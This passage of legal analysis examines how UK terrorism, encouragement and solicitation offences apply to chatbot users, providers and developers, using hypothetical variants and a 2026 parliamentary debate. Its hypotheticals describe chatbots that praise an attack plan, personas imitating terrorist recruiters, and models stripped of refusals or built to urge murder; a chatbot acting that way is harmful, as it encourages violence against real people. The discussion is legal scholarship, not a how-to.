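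This is right about the user, even though the provider's employees can sometimes read conversations. A moderator who opens a flagged chat is not the public, and the user was not trying to encourage the moderator. A prosecutor would also be stretching section 12(1A) to say that the user had directed his opinions to a member of staff.

The result is odd, because the same conversation between two people could be criminal. A man who tells a friend in a private message that Islamic State deserves support may be guilty under section 12(1A), but he isn't if he tells a chatbot. Hall notes that the terrorism statutes don't restrict conversations with chatbots unless the user starts preparing an attack or obtains instructional material, which other offences cover. He does not recommend extending section 1 to private communications, which he thinks would have far-reaching and not necessarily desirable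 consequences.

### A bot that posts to many people

In scenario B, a chatbot is active on a platform such as X or Telegram, perhaps commenting on other people's posts, and many users can see its output. The public element is easier to establish here, depending on the number of users and the circumstances. Hall thinks the main difficulty is the mental element. In his view, a person who prompts the bot is not guilty under section 1 or 2 unless the prosecution can prove that the person could predict its output. Otherwise, the person has not published a statement whose likely consequences they understood.

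The same problem arises under section 12, because the prosecution would have to show that the defendant invited support for a banned group, or expressed a supportive opinion, through a bot whose exact words he did not know. Section 13 is more promising for prosecutors because it requires no intention to show support. Hall gives the example of a user who tells the bot that he loves Hamas and asks it for the group's flag to show to his online friends.

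Hall's view is persuasive when applied to a passer-by who asks a bot an ordinary question and gets a call to violence in reply, but less so when applied to the person who runs the bot. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person can be aware that a bot will probably praise terrorism without knowing which words it will use. Suppose a man instructs a bot to imitate an Islamic State recruiter and connects it to a public account, where it posts dozens of calls for attacks. If he reads them and leaves the bot running, he would struggle to maintain that he had no idea what it might post next, and the prosecution can charge him under section 1 over the later posts.

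He also seems to be a publisher. Under section 20(4)(c) of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, a person publishes a statement if he uses someone else's electronic service to enable or facilitate public access to it. The man does this by running the bot's account on X. The prosecution would not need to show that he "caused another" to publish. That phrase probably requires the other to be a person, which would exclude a bot.

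Hall concludes that none of the publication offences applies to someone who creates, trains or distributes a chatbot, even one intended for public conversations. That reading is generally sound for a developer who hands over a model and has no further involvement. But Hall uses "upstream" for everyone other than the end user, and these people have very different degrees of control. Someone who keeps a bot posting to the public is much more like a person running a propaganda channel than like a software engineer.

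### Whether the provider publishes the replies

Hall thinks section 1 is unlikely to apply to those upstream because they do not appear to publish what the AI produces. He cites *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a libel case in which the High Court held that Google had not published the text snippets that its search engine displayed automatically. The comparison is limited, partly because Google's software took the snippets from other people's web pages, while a chatbot's reply is new text. More importantly, the judge was applying the common law of libel, and the 2006 Act has its own definition of publishing.

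Section 20(4)(b) defines publishing a statement broadly, to include "providing electronically any service by means of which the public have access to" it. A developer who trains a model and licenses it to another company might not be providing such a service. A chatbot's provider does provide an electronic service, so whether it publishes a statement under this provision depends on whether the public have access to the statement through that service.

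"The public" includes any section of the public, in Britain or abroad, and any group open to the public, even if people must pay to join. Requiring users to register or subscribe therefore does not make the audience private. A company with millions of users is dealing with the public in the ordinary sense.

But each of those users normally sees only his own replies. The Act refers to access to "the statement", and the public cannot read a chatbot's reply to one user. A prosecutor might compare the service to a telephone line that plays the same recorded sermon to each caller. The callers listen separately, but the public plainly has access to the sermon. The comparison works if the chatbot gives everyone the same greeting or stock answer, but fails when it composes a different reply for each person. Under the general rules for reading statutes, the plural "members of the public" can include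 one member, but this does not make a single user "the public".

A court would therefore probably reject a section 1 charge based on a single reply in a closed conversation. The prosecution's case would be stronger if the chatbot had given thousands of people essentially the same encouragement, but it would have to persuade the court that similar replies were a single statement. No British court appears to have decided the point.

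Section 2 avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the public, but Hall still thinks it doesn't cover generative AI. He accepts that generative AI might be a "service", but reads the reference to a service that enables people to obtain or read a publication as covering only publications that already exist, not new ones that users create with the service.

The wording does not clearly support that limit where the provider runs the chatbot. The model generates the text on the provider's computers and the provider sends it to the user, so the text exists as an electronic record by the time it arrives. Similarly, a bookshop that prints a terrorist manual only when a customer orders it is still selling a terrorist publication. The separate provision on transmitting a publication's contents electronically also seems to describe what the provider does, and Hall does not discuss it at this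 point. The chatbot's replies reach a human, the user, so Hall's observation that a closed conversation disseminates nothing to another human is true only of the user's messages.

A court would still have reasons to be cautious. Parliament passed the Act in 2006 to deal with booksellers, websites and people who share files, and judges usually resolve real doubt about the scope of a criminal offence in the defendant's favour. They might also hesitate to treat each fragment of a conversation as a publication. The better view is that section 2 could cover the provider's conduct, but this is uncertain.

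The mental element would still protect most providers. A large company knows that its chatbot will sometimes produce dreadful content, as published tests have shown, but recklessness also requires that taking the risk was unreasonable. A company that tests its model, trains it to refuse and responds to failures can argue convincingly that the risk it took was reasonable. That argument would be much weaker if the company learned that its chatbot regularly praises attackers and did nothing because the conversations keep users engaged. Even then, the prosecution would need to attribute that knowledge to the company, usually through a senior manager.

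Sections 12(1) and 12(1A) are harder to apply to providers. A chatbot has no opinions or beliefs to express, and a company that provides a general-purpose chatbot is not expressing its own when a reply praises Hamas. Hall thinks that merely training or supplying an AI model is not inviting support or making a supportive statement, even if someone trained the model to do those things. If the model then produced a statement for someone who committed the offence, the trainer might be liable as an accessory.

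### Disclaimers, police notices and hosting

A provider accused of recklessness could rely on a defence in sections 1 and 2 if it shows that the words neither expressed its views nor had its endorsement, and that this was clear in all the circumstances. The defence is not available if the prosecution proves that the provider intended to encourage terrorism. Under section 2, it also does not apply to material that is a terrorist publication because it is useful to attackers.

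Most large providers forbid violent uses and warn that replies may be wrong. These rules and warnings would help a provider show that it did not endorse a reply, but small print might not be enough if a chatbot under the company's own brand warmly tells the user that his plan is right. There is little guidance on how clear the lack of endorsement must be. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, no reported case has involved the section 1 defence.

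Section 3 allows a police officer to weaken the defence by serving a notice. The officer declares that a statement or publication is unlawfully terrorism-related and requires the recipient to change it or remove it from public access. If the recipient does not comply within two working days, without a reasonable excuse, the law treats the recipient as endorsing the material. The notice does not by itself create an offence, and the prosecution must still prove publication and the mental element. However, a company that has received a notice can hardly say it did not know about the risk.

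These notices suit a video at a fixed address. A chatbot's reply in a closed conversation is not available to the public, so there is nothing to take down, and deleting it would not stop the model from producing another like it. Under the *Terrorism Act 2006*, if someone complies with a notice and then publishes a statement that is for all practical purposes the same, the notice can apply to the repeat, unless they took every reasonable step to prevent it and acted properly once they knew of it. Applying this rule to a chatbot would raise disputes about its guardrails and about how similar two replies have to be. Those disputes may never arise, because the police have never used the section 3 procedure, which the Independent Reviewer has called a "hollow measure".

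The Act contains no exemption for hosts. Regulations from 2007 that implemented the EU's e-commerce directive added protection for services that only transmit or store information supplied by others, as long as a host does not know that the material is unlawful and removes it promptly after finding out. Any of this protection that survives Brexit may cover a persona's description, which a user wrote and the platform stores, but it is unlikely to cover the chatbot's replies, because the provider's own system generates them.

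### The 2026 dispute over glorification

In 2026, Parliament debated whether to widen section 1, for reasons unrelated to AI. On 18 March, Baroness Foster proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill covering statements that glorify terrorism and relate to a banned organisation. Under her amendment, such statements could be an offence even if the public could not infer that they should emulate the acts. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that prosecutors had never used section 1 in Northern Ireland and had rarely used it in England and Wales. She feared that open praise of terrorists was making terrorism seem normal to young people.

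The emulation test concerns what the public could reasonably infer, and recklessness is enough for the mental element, as the minister, Lord Hanson, pointed out. Foster and her supporter Lord Polak therefore overstated the requirement when they said that prosecutors currently have to prove that the speaker intended others to copy the acts. Polak argued more convincingly that propagandists know the legal limits and praise attackers without openly calling for imitation, though a court can find an implied call in the circumstances.

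Lord Anderson, a former Independent Reviewer, objected that the amendment would punish unpleasant opinions whether or not they had any effect, and that it could become a police matter to say that the Tamil Tigers, a banned group, had fought bravely for their homeland. He suggested that prosecutors make more use of section 12(1A), Parallel Parliament reports. Hanson added that Hall had strongly advised against removing the "historical safeguard", as the emulation test was called in the debate. Hall gave that advice after reviewing the law in response to the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. His report as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, *Terrorism and Protests* (2023), warned that terrorism offences should prevent terrorist harm, not other wrongs such as antisemitism.

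The Lords passed the amendment anyway. On 14 April, MPs rejected it by 278 votes to 73, according to Beyond the Vote's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Labour MPs cast nearly all the votes against it, Liberal Democrats cast most of the votes for it, and no Conservative MP voted. The emulation test was still part of the offence when the Independent Reviewer published his explanation of it in June.

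If the amendment had become law, more chatbot output would have met the definition of encouragement. A persona that celebrated an Islamic State attack, without suggesting that anyone repeat it, would have been a clearer case. The amendment would not have changed the law on the harder questions about chatbots, which are who publishes a reply, whether a single user counts as the public, and what a provider must know. According to the House of Commons Library, peers also proposed amendments to the same Bill to create separate offences of creating or providing chatbots that can produce illegal content.

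The argument about the threshold continued after the vote. In July, Prinsley (2026) reported in *‘Support for terrorism going unpunished’ shadow justice secretary warns* that the security minister did not think a preacher who had mourned Hezbollah met the threshold for an offence. By then, the government had asked Hall for an independent review of section 1. The review's *Terms of Reference* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026) cover how prosecutors have used the offence since 2006, what evidence they need, why arrests may not lead to charges, whether the law should change, and how section 1 can and should operate online.

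Neither the terms of reference nor the June explanation mentions AI or machine-made statements, though the question about the online environment is wide enough to include them. The explanation calls the act of publishing "straightforward". That is accurate when someone posts a sermon, but not when a chatbot answers one user in private.

In November, the Home Office announced that Rupert Jones, a former judge, would succeed Hall (*Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed*, 2026). In early December, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation was still inviting views on the commissioned review (*Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website*) and had posted no final report on the review's page (*Independent Review of Section 1 Terrorism Act 2006*).

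### The three variants

In all three variants of the running example, the attacker commits no publication offence by talking to the chatbot. He would commit one only if he passed on its replies or published his own encouragement.

In variant 1, the company's general-purpose chatbot praises a plan to attack a politician. A reasonable person would understand the replies as encouragement of terrorism, but only the attacker sees them, so a section 1 charge against the company would probably fail. Section 2 might cover sending him the replies, but if no employee knew about the conversation and the company had taken sensible precautions, the prosecution could not prove recklessness. If monitoring flagged the account, a senior manager read the messages, and the company let the chatbot go on praising the plan, there would be an arguable case under section 2, although it would depend on a reading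 of the Act that Hall rejects. The company would also argue that its rules against violence made clear that it did not endorse the replies.

In Variant 2, prosecutors have a simpler starting point because they can use words that a human wrote. The creator of the terrorist-leader persona has probably given it a public profile and perhaps a fixed greeting. If either encourages people to carry out attacks, he has published a statement to the public under section 1, and prosecutors do not need to rely on anything the model generated. If the persona belongs to a banned group, section 12 may apply as well. A creator who meant it as a joke could argue that he did not endorse the words and was not reckless, but he would have to show that his lack of endorsement was clear to people who found the persona, and many online parodies are not clear.

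It would be harder to charge him over the private replies. Under section 20(5), providing a service includes making a facility available, so he may have provided a service by offering the persona to others. Whether section 2 then applies depends on how the disagreement about newly generated publications is resolved. The platform is at less risk of liability than the creator unless it learns what the persona is doing. The police could also serve a section 3 notice about the profile, since it stays in one place and the platform can remove it.

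In variant 3, the supporter of the banned group wants attacks to happen, so his intention is easier to prove. But releasing a model is not obviously making a statement, and if the attacker runs the model on his own computer, nobody sends him the replies. Section 2 can apply to the propaganda the supporter used for training if he also shares those files, or keeps them in order to share them. A web page urging people to download the model and carry out attacks could be a section 1 statement.

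The *Terrorism Act 2006* may allow a court to treat the model file as a terrorist publication. An article includes anything that stores data, and under section 20(8) its contents include anything that suitable apparatus can reproduce from it. Parliament presumably had discs and recordings in mind. But models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and if this one could reproduce a manifesto calling for murder, a prosecutor could argue that the file contained the manifesto. The prosecutor would need expert evidence of what the model could reproduce. The argument is much weaker for new text that the model composes.

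Hall's objection that a developer cannot know exactly what his chatbot will produce is weaker under section 2. It is enough that the defendant intends his conduct to encourage or assist terrorism, or is reckless about whether it will, and he need not have a particular attack in mind. The supporter has that intention when he releases the file, even though he has never heard of the man who downloads it.

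## UK offences of preparing, instructing and assisting, applied to developers

Other UK offences cover what a person does to bring about an attack, and require no proof that anyone published anything. A developer who wants his model to help attackers can commit several of these offences before anyone uses it, but he usually commits none if he only knows that someone may misuse it.

### Why help is easier to punish than encouragement

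Hall points out that criminal law generally does not punish expression, and that legislators have been cautious about punishing words in terrorism law. Bomb-making instructions are also words, but they are useful to an attacker whether or not they persuade him of anything. A court can usually judge how useful they are by reading them, while whether words amount to encouragement depends heavily on the audience and the context.

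Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers information useful to terrorists. New Law Journal's *R v K* (2008) reports that the Court of Appeal held that the section covers only documents likely to give practical assistance to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A document that simply encourages terrorism falls outside it. If a chatbot explains how to build a detonator and then calls the user a hero, only the explanation counts under section 58.

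Hall concludes that terrorism legislation covers help for attackers "generously", including help from generative AI. The main offences are these:

| Offence | What the defendant does | Mental element | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5, 2006 Act | Anything in preparation for terrorism | Intention to commit acts of terrorism or assist another to do so | Life |
| Section 6(1), 2006 Act | Provides instruction in terrorist skills | Knowledge that a recipient intends to use them for terrorism | Life |
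| Section 54(1), 2000 Act | Provides instruction in making or using firearms, explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Defence if the purpose was wholly unconnected with terrorism | Life |
| Section 57, 2000 Act | Possesses an article | Intention that someone use it to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism | 15 years |
| Section 58, 2000 Act | Collects, records, possesses or views online information useful to an attacker | No terrorist purpose needed; defence of reasonable excuse | 15 years |

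### Preparing for an attack

Before 2006, prosecutors who wanted to stop a plot early had to charge an attempt, which requires more than mere preparation, or a conspiracy, which requires an agreement. According to the explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006*, both also required a specific planned offence. Under section 5 of the Act, a general intention to commit or assist terrorism is enough, and the preparation can be "any conduct". Lowe observes in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts* that police can therefore consider arresting a suspect who is still preparing.

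A user who asks a chatbot how to attack a building, intending to attack it, commits the offence of preparing terrorist acts, and so does a developer who trains a model intending it to help other people carry out attacks. Hall thinks a person who created a model designed to produce attack instructions would probably commit the offence.

A developer charged under section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* would have a weak defence if he argued that he had no particular attacker in mind. The section covers preparation for "acts of terrorism generally", and someone who wants to assist terrorism generally can seldom know who will carry it out. However, section 5 does not specify whether the defendant must know whom he means to help, while section 6 refers expressly to helping people "whose identities are not yet known". A defence lawyer could argue that Parliament left those words out of section 5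 on purpose.

The makers of general-purpose models have a better argument, which is that a company does not build a chatbot "in preparation for giving effect to" an intention to help a terrorist, even if it is virtually certain that one will use it. Those words suggest that the defendant must be working towards the attack.

The conduct must also be preparation for an act of terrorism, and Hall thinks that encouraging terrorism is not itself an act of terrorism. On his reading, section 5 covers a developer who builds a model to explain bomb-making but not one who builds a model to write propaganda. He advises against removing this limit, because someone could then commit the offence by sharpening a pencil to write a placard encouraging terrorism.

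### Giving instruction

Section 6 covers instruction in handling noxious substances and in almost any technique that someone could use for terrorism. It applies even when the instruction is offered to people generally. Hall therefore thinks that a developer who designs a model to teach terrorist skills, intending to assist attackers, also commits this offence.

Section 6 requires the instructor to know that a recipient intends to use the skills for terrorism. If a developer uploads a model to a public site, merely hoping that an attacker will find it does not meet that requirement. The prosecution would have a better case if the developer had sent it to a chat group whose members had said they were planning an attack.

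He must also have this knowledge when he provides the instruction. If he releases a model for download and has no further involvement, anything he learns afterwards probably doesn't count. A provider that runs the model as a service faces a greater risk of liability, because it arguably provides instruction with each reply and may by then have learned what the user intends.

Section 54 covers fewer subjects, mainly firearms, explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes making instruction available to people generally. The prosecution does not have to begin by proving a terrorist purpose, but the defendant has a defence if his involvement was wholly for a purpose other than terrorism. Once he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A company whose general-purpose chatbot explains how to make explosives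 comes close to committing this offence, but it could easily show that its purpose was commercial.

Receiving terrorist instruction is also an offence. Hall doubts that the offence covers a user who exploits a general-purpose model to teach himself, because no other person is training him. It could apply if a developer has specially adapted the model and is therefore training the user through it. The distinction will rarely matter to an attacker, who would be guilty under section 5 anyway.

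### Possessing a model

Section 57 covers possession of articles, including computers and documents, for terrorist purposes. In the leading case, the defendants had extremist literature on discs and hard drives, and the prosecution alleged that they planned to train in Pakistan and fight in Afghanistan. According to New Law Journal's *R v Zafar and others, R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions because section 57 requires a direct connection between the article and an act of terrorism. The judge had not told the jury that each defendant must have intended to use the material to incite the others to fight.

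Hall accepts that section 57 covers a developer who keeps a model in order to plan a bombing. A general-purpose model on a company's servers is not connected with any attack in that way.

Hall rules out section 57 for models designed to write propaganda, again because encouragement is not an act of terrorism. But the section also covers possession for the "instigation" of such an act, and the court in *Zafar* held that this includes possessing a document in order to incite someone to commit one. The court held this with some hesitation because it doubted that Parliament had propaganda in mind. Under *Zafar*, a man who keeps a chatbot on his computer to incite people to carry out attacks seems to commit the offence, but only if he wants the attacks and not merely more propaganda.

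Section 58 can apply to people who have no interest in terrorism. In *Regina v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the prosecution need not show a terrorist purpose. But the information must by its nature be designed to provide practical assistance to a terrorist, and any excuse must be objectively reasonable. Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J [2009] UKHL 13* (2009) records that neither mental illness nor a wish to "wind up" prison officers was a reasonable excuse. Since 2019, the Act has listed journalism, academic research and having no reason to know what a document contained as reasonable excuses. The list is not exhaustive, so safety researchers outside universities can still argue that their work was a reasonable excuse.

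Advice from a chatbot on driving a vehicle into pedestrians on a bridge could fall under section 58 if the user keeps it. Hall argues that the model itself can also count as information useful to terrorists if someone has specially adapted it to provide attack-planning information, even though a user must question it to get precise instructions. He compares it to an electronic key that opens a file of such information, which the House of Lords thought section 58 would cover.

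The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the file behind the key already exists, while a model composes its answer when the user asks. A court would have to accept that the model's internal numbers contain the information in some form. That is easier to accept if the developer trained the model on bomb manuals and it can reproduce them than if it combines harmless chemical facts into something new. No reported British case seems to have tested this point.

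Hall's argument would not make every dangerous model illegal to own. A general-purpose model can answer some questions about explosives, but nobody designed it for terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism tested models whose refusals had been removed, and these usually weren't designed for terrorists either. Their makers often want a program that will discuss anything, including sex, drugs and fraud. If section 58 covered all such models, thousands of hobbyists would need to show a reasonable excuse.

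Another difficulty is proving possession, because most people use chatbots online and never hold a copy of the model. Since 2019, section 58 has also covered viewing documents and records over the internet, but Hall does not think this extends to every interaction with a model. He suggests that section 58 prosecutions could decline if people ask chatbots for instructions instead of keeping manuals.

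If a provider stores a conversation that contains workable bomb instructions, it has an electronic record of the kind section 58 covers. It would have a reasonable excuse if it had no reason to know the record was there, and probably also if it kept the record to investigate misuse or help the police.

### The encouraging or assisting offences

A developer can also be guilty of encouraging or assisting someone else's offence under sections 44 to 46 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. These sections apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and replaced the common-law offence of incitement. The Justice Select Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* criticised the Ministry of Justice for describing legal commentators' "trenchant criticism" of the law as "interest". Hall calls the law complicated and notes that prosecutors rarely use it.

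The prosecution must first prove that the defendant did an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence. The act can be a course of conduct, such as running a service for months, and the offence need not take place. Hall gives the example of someone who sends another person a chatbot to help them generate bomb instructions. The sender can be guilty even if the chatbot never produces any instructions.

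The prosecution must then prove one of three states of mind. Under section 44, the defendant must intend to encourage or assist the offence, and a court cannot infer that intent merely because the encouragement or assistance was foreseeable. This protects a developer who expects a few of his millions of users to misuse the model. Under section 45, he need only believe that the offence will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers a person who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed but doesn't know which. The belief can be conditional, for example that the user will attack if he can obtain a weapon.

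If the other person's offence requires a particular state of mind, the prosecution must normally prove that the defendant believed that person would have it, or was reckless about whether he would. For instance, a developer accused of assisting terrorist fundraising could not be convicted for helping someone write a charity appeal that the developer honestly believed was genuine.

#### Developers at a distance

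Hall thinks section 44 covers a person who, with the necessary intention, gives a model directly to the user, but seldom anyone earlier in the supply chain. He relies on section 66, which treats a person who "arranges for" someone else to do an encouraging or assisting act as having done it. A developer who trains a model that a third party later hosts has not normally arranged for the host to do anything.

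Section 66 may not limit liability as much as Hall suggests. It provides that a person who arranges for someone else to do an act is "also" to be treated as having done it, so it appears to extend liability to people who did not themselves do anything capable of assisting. Uploading a terrorist model is itself capable of assisting anyone who downloads it. If a developer uploads one to help attackers, the prosecution may not need section 66, even though the attackers get the model through a website. Hall's reading is more persuasive for an engineer who worked on one component and had no part in the release.

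He also sees a problem of proof when the user's offence is publishing propaganda. Much propaganda is lawful, so the prosecution would have to show that the developer intended to assist the small part of it that is criminal. Section 47 makes this slightly easier, because the developer need only intend to assist the act that would amount to the offence. The developer must have in mind material that is in fact criminal, but doesn't need to know that the law makes it so.

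#### Excluded offences

Parliament saw a danger in punishing people for believing that someone else would commit an offence that is several steps from any attack. It therefore excluded a list of offences from sections 45 and 46, including solicitation of murder and, from the *Terrorism Act 2006*, encouraging terrorism, disseminating terrorist publications, preparation, providing training and part of the offence of receiving training. Only section 44, which covers intentional assistance, applies to these offences.

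Murder is not excluded, and Hall notes that sections 12, 13, 54 and 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 are not excluded either. He finds this inconsistent. A developer can be guilty of assisting a section 58 offence if he believes that someone will use his model to make a bomb manual, but he is not guilty of assisting a section 1 offence if he believes that someone will use it to call for bombings.

The rules on belief could in theory affect large companies. Hall thinks it would be hard to prove that a developer believed someone would commit an offence under section 54 or 58 unless the model was specially adapted. That view seems doubtful for a company that measures misuse of its own chatbot and knows that some requests for weapons instructions succeed. Such a company could argue that expecting, on statistical grounds, that somebody will commit some crime is not the same as believing that "the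 offence" will be committed. There is little case law to settle the matter.

#### Acting reasonably

A defendant is not guilty under any of the three sections if he proves that his conduct was reasonable in the circumstances as he knew them or reasonably believed them to be. The court considers the seriousness of the anticipated offence, the defendant's purpose and any authority he claims to have had. Hall expects courts to have great difficulty applying this defence to a general-purpose model, which may have many benefits and also be capable of assisting terrorists.

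The easiest cases would be at the extremes. A company has a good claim to have acted reasonably if it tests its chatbot, blocks requests for weapons instructions and closes dangerous accounts. It would find it much harder to meet its burden of proving this if it switched those protections off to attract users, knowing what would follow.

### Failing to add safeguards

Under section 65 of the 2007 Act, failing to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty can count as an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence. Hall considers whether a developer might be liable for omitting guardrails, or for leaving a model unchanged after learning that people misuse it. The prosecution would first have to identify a duty on the developer.

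The most promising source of a duty to act is *R v Miller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1983. Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went back to sleep in another room. He was guilty of arson because he had created a danger and, once aware of it, did nothing to counteract it. By analogy, a developer who discovers that their model is producing attack plans has created a danger that they ought to reduce.

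Hall strongly doubts that a court would accept the analogy, because no precedent applies the duty to a danger that arises from helping people produce speech. The maker of a word processor, for example, has no duty to stop people writing incitement with it. *Miller* also differs in a way Hall does not stress, because the mattress would burn without anyone else's decision, while an attack requires a user to choose violence. Even if a court found a duty, the prosecution would have to prove intention or belief.

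The question of omissions matters most for a developer who has released a model and can no longer control it. A provider that runs the model, by contrast, acts each time its computers answer a user. If it keeps serving a man who has said he plans to commit murder, the prosecution can rely on that continued service and need not treat the missing safeguard as an omission.

Hall mentions section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to fail, without reasonable excuse, to report information that a person knows or believes might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism. A moderator in London who reads a credible plan and does not report it could therefore be guilty, however the chatbot replied. The offence does not in practice reach a moderator in California who never comes to Britain.

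### A bot built to urge murder

Hall concludes that sections 44 and 45 are not much help against chatbots designed to radicalise people, "however malign" the developer's intentions. He reasons that a user commits no terrorism offence by talking to a chatbot in a closed conversation, so the developer has no offence to encourage or assist. This is correct if the only offence considered is a publication offence by the user. But a developer who builds a chatbot to persuade people to kill is encouraging murder, which section 44 covers.

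Suppose a man instructs a chatbot to befriend lonely users and persuade them to kill politicians, and puts it online because he wants such killings to happen. He is trying to encourage the users themselves, so it does not matter that each conversation is private, and he does not need to intend that anyone publish anything. The prosecution could also allege that he encouraged the users to commit the section 5 offence of preparing attacks. Section 44 covers encouragement of that offence, although the offences based on belief do not.

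Section 4 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861 may fit even better. It makes it a crime to solicit, encourage, persuade or endeavour to persuade any person to murder someone else, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The encouragement need not be addressed to a particular person. In 1881, a court upheld the conviction of Johann Most, an anarchist editor in London, for a newspaper article that praised the assassination of the Tsar and urged others to follow the example.

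*R v Farooqi & Others* (Judge, Treacy and Sharp, 2013) concerned solicitation that took place largely in private conversation. Munir Farooqi ran an Islamic stall in Manchester, where two undercover police officers posed as vulnerable young men. Over about a year, he befriended them, showed them extremist films and encouraged them to fight in Afghanistan or Pakistan. A jury convicted him on three counts of soliciting murder, although the officers never intended to kill anyone. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions.

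The jury also convicted Farooqi of preparing acts of terrorism under section 5. The prosecution argued that he had been radicalising men for violent jihad, so persuasion was a large part of the preparation. This suggests that section 5 can cover someone who grooms others for attacks, despite Hall's view that encouragement falls outside it. But the case is limited authority on this point, because Farooqi's group also discussed arrangements for going abroad, and his appeal was about his barrister's misconduct at the trial, not the scope of section 5.

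If a chatbot took Farooqi's place, the defence could argue that the man who built it did not know what it would write. But he would have known its purpose, and the prosecution has to prove that he intended to encourage murder, not that he chose each sentence. Hall's objection that a developer cannot intend content within the narrow terrorism definitions does not apply, because those definitions are not part of the offence.

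The defence might also argue that the chatbot did the encouraging and its builder was involved only indirectly. Hall reads the 2007 Act as mainly covering direct encouragement. But the chatbot is not another person who freely decided to encourage murder. A man who posts recordings urging people to kill encourages the listeners through the recordings, and using an automated letter-writing program instead would make little difference. A chatbot is less predictable than a recording or such a program, so the comparison weakens as the builder's instructions become vaguer.

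The better argument for the defence is that the user may have produced the encouragement himself, for example if a chatbot instructed to play a gloomy revolutionary endorsed murder only after hours of coaxing. The prosecution would want the builder's standing instructions to the chatbot, his training data and his messages to associates. An instruction such as "convince them to attack" would be powerful evidence, even though it contains none of the words the killer read.

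Existing law therefore seems to cover more than Hall accepts, at least when a developer wants people to die. It does not cover a company that is merely careless about whether its chatbot encourages murder, because section 44 and solicitation both require more than recklessness. Section 45 could apply to a person who believes that a user will commit murder and that the chatbot will encourage the user to do it, but few developers believe this of any user.

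Solicitation and murder are not terrorism offences, but the court can recognise a terrorist connection at sentencing. The Home Secretary, Mahmood (2025), explains in *Response to the 2023 annual report* that, since the law was expanded in 2021, courts have had to consider whether any non-terrorism offence with a maximum sentence of more than two years has a terrorist connection. A conviction for soliciting murder could therefore have some of the consequences of a terrorism conviction.

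### How a company commits these offences

Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a company is also guilty if one of its senior managers intentionally assists terrorism in the course of their job. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) advises that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their actual influence, not their job title. The head of a large chatbot product would probably qualify, but an engineer who trains one version of a model or a moderator who reads flagged conversations probably would not.

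One senior manager must have committed the whole offence. Suppose a moderator believes that a user is about to kill someone, while the head of the product, who has never heard of him, decides to keep accounts like his open. The moderator's belief and the manager's decision cannot be combined to make an offence under section 250. There could be an offence only if the moderator told the manager, who then kept the service running with the necessary intention, knowledge or belief. Large organisations can avoid liability simply because their staff do not pass information to senior managers.

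### Conduct abroad and consent to prosecute

Most leading chatbot companies are based outside Britain, but several of the offences cover what they do abroad. Sections 5 and 6 of the 2006 Act and section 54 of the 2000 Act apply to conduct abroad by people of any nationality and by foreign companies. For conduct wholly abroad, sections 57 and 58 of the 2000 Act apply only to individuals who are UK nationals or residents.

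This difference affects liability under section 250. A company is not guilty through its senior manager if all the conduct took place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. A Californian company would therefore be protected if its British manager possessed a terrorist manual in San Francisco, but not if the manager trained a model there in order to help terrorists, because section 5 would cover the company's own conduct. Osborne Clarke describes the protection as limited.

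Under the 2007 Act, by contrast, a person anywhere in the world can be guilty if he knows or believes that the act he anticipates might take place at least partly in England or Wales. Northern Ireland has an equivalent rule. A developer who releases a terrorist model in English to the whole world would struggle to deny having that knowledge or belief. If the prosecution cannot prove it, jurisdiction depends on a further schedule and the Attorney General must consent to the prosecution. The 1861 Act has no comparable modern rule for someone who solicits murder from abroad, although prosecutors could argue that the offence takes place where the user reads the words.

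Online services established in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have an additional protection that dates from Britain's membership of the EU. Prosecutors can charge them under the 2007 Act only if the case is necessary for public policy, the service seriously threatens that policy and the prosecution is proportionate. A French chatbot provider could rely on this protection, unlike an American one.

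The consent rules for the publication offences also apply to the terrorism offences described here and to a charge of encouraging or assisting one of them, but not to solicitation of murder.

Even where UK courts have jurisdiction, Hall expects many of the people who develop AI to be beyond the reach of British police. In her December 2025 reply to him, Mahmood noted his conclusion that existing terrorism law, together with the 2007 Act, is generally sufficient where someone intends AI to be used for terrorism. But she recognised "some practical challenges" in applying it to "upstream" actors such as developers and data engineers, and said that the Home Office was considering legislation. Her letter does not list the challenges. Those Hall identifies are mainly about proving intention and connecting a developer to the user's offence, and they would also arise with developers based in the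 UK.

### Preparation and assistance in the three variants

In all three variants of the running example, the attacker is guilty of preparing an act of terrorism under section 5 well before he reaches the politician. Telling the chatbot about the plan is evidence of his intention, and looking for a weapon or studying the politician's movements would be preparation.

In variant 1, the company that offers the general-purpose chatbot does not intend to help the man, so sections 5 and 44 do not apply. If no employee has heard of him, sections 6 and 45 do not apply either. But suppose monitoring flags the conversation and a senior manager reads it. If she believes that he will commit murder and that the replies will encourage him, and she leaves the account open, there is a case under section 45 against both her and the company. If the chatbot is also teaching him how to carry out the attack,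 she may know enough for section 6. Belief is a demanding standard, though. OpenAI explained its decision on the Tumbler Ridge attacker by saying that it saw no sign of an imminent attack, and that explanation would be a defence to a section 45 charge if a jury thought it might be true.

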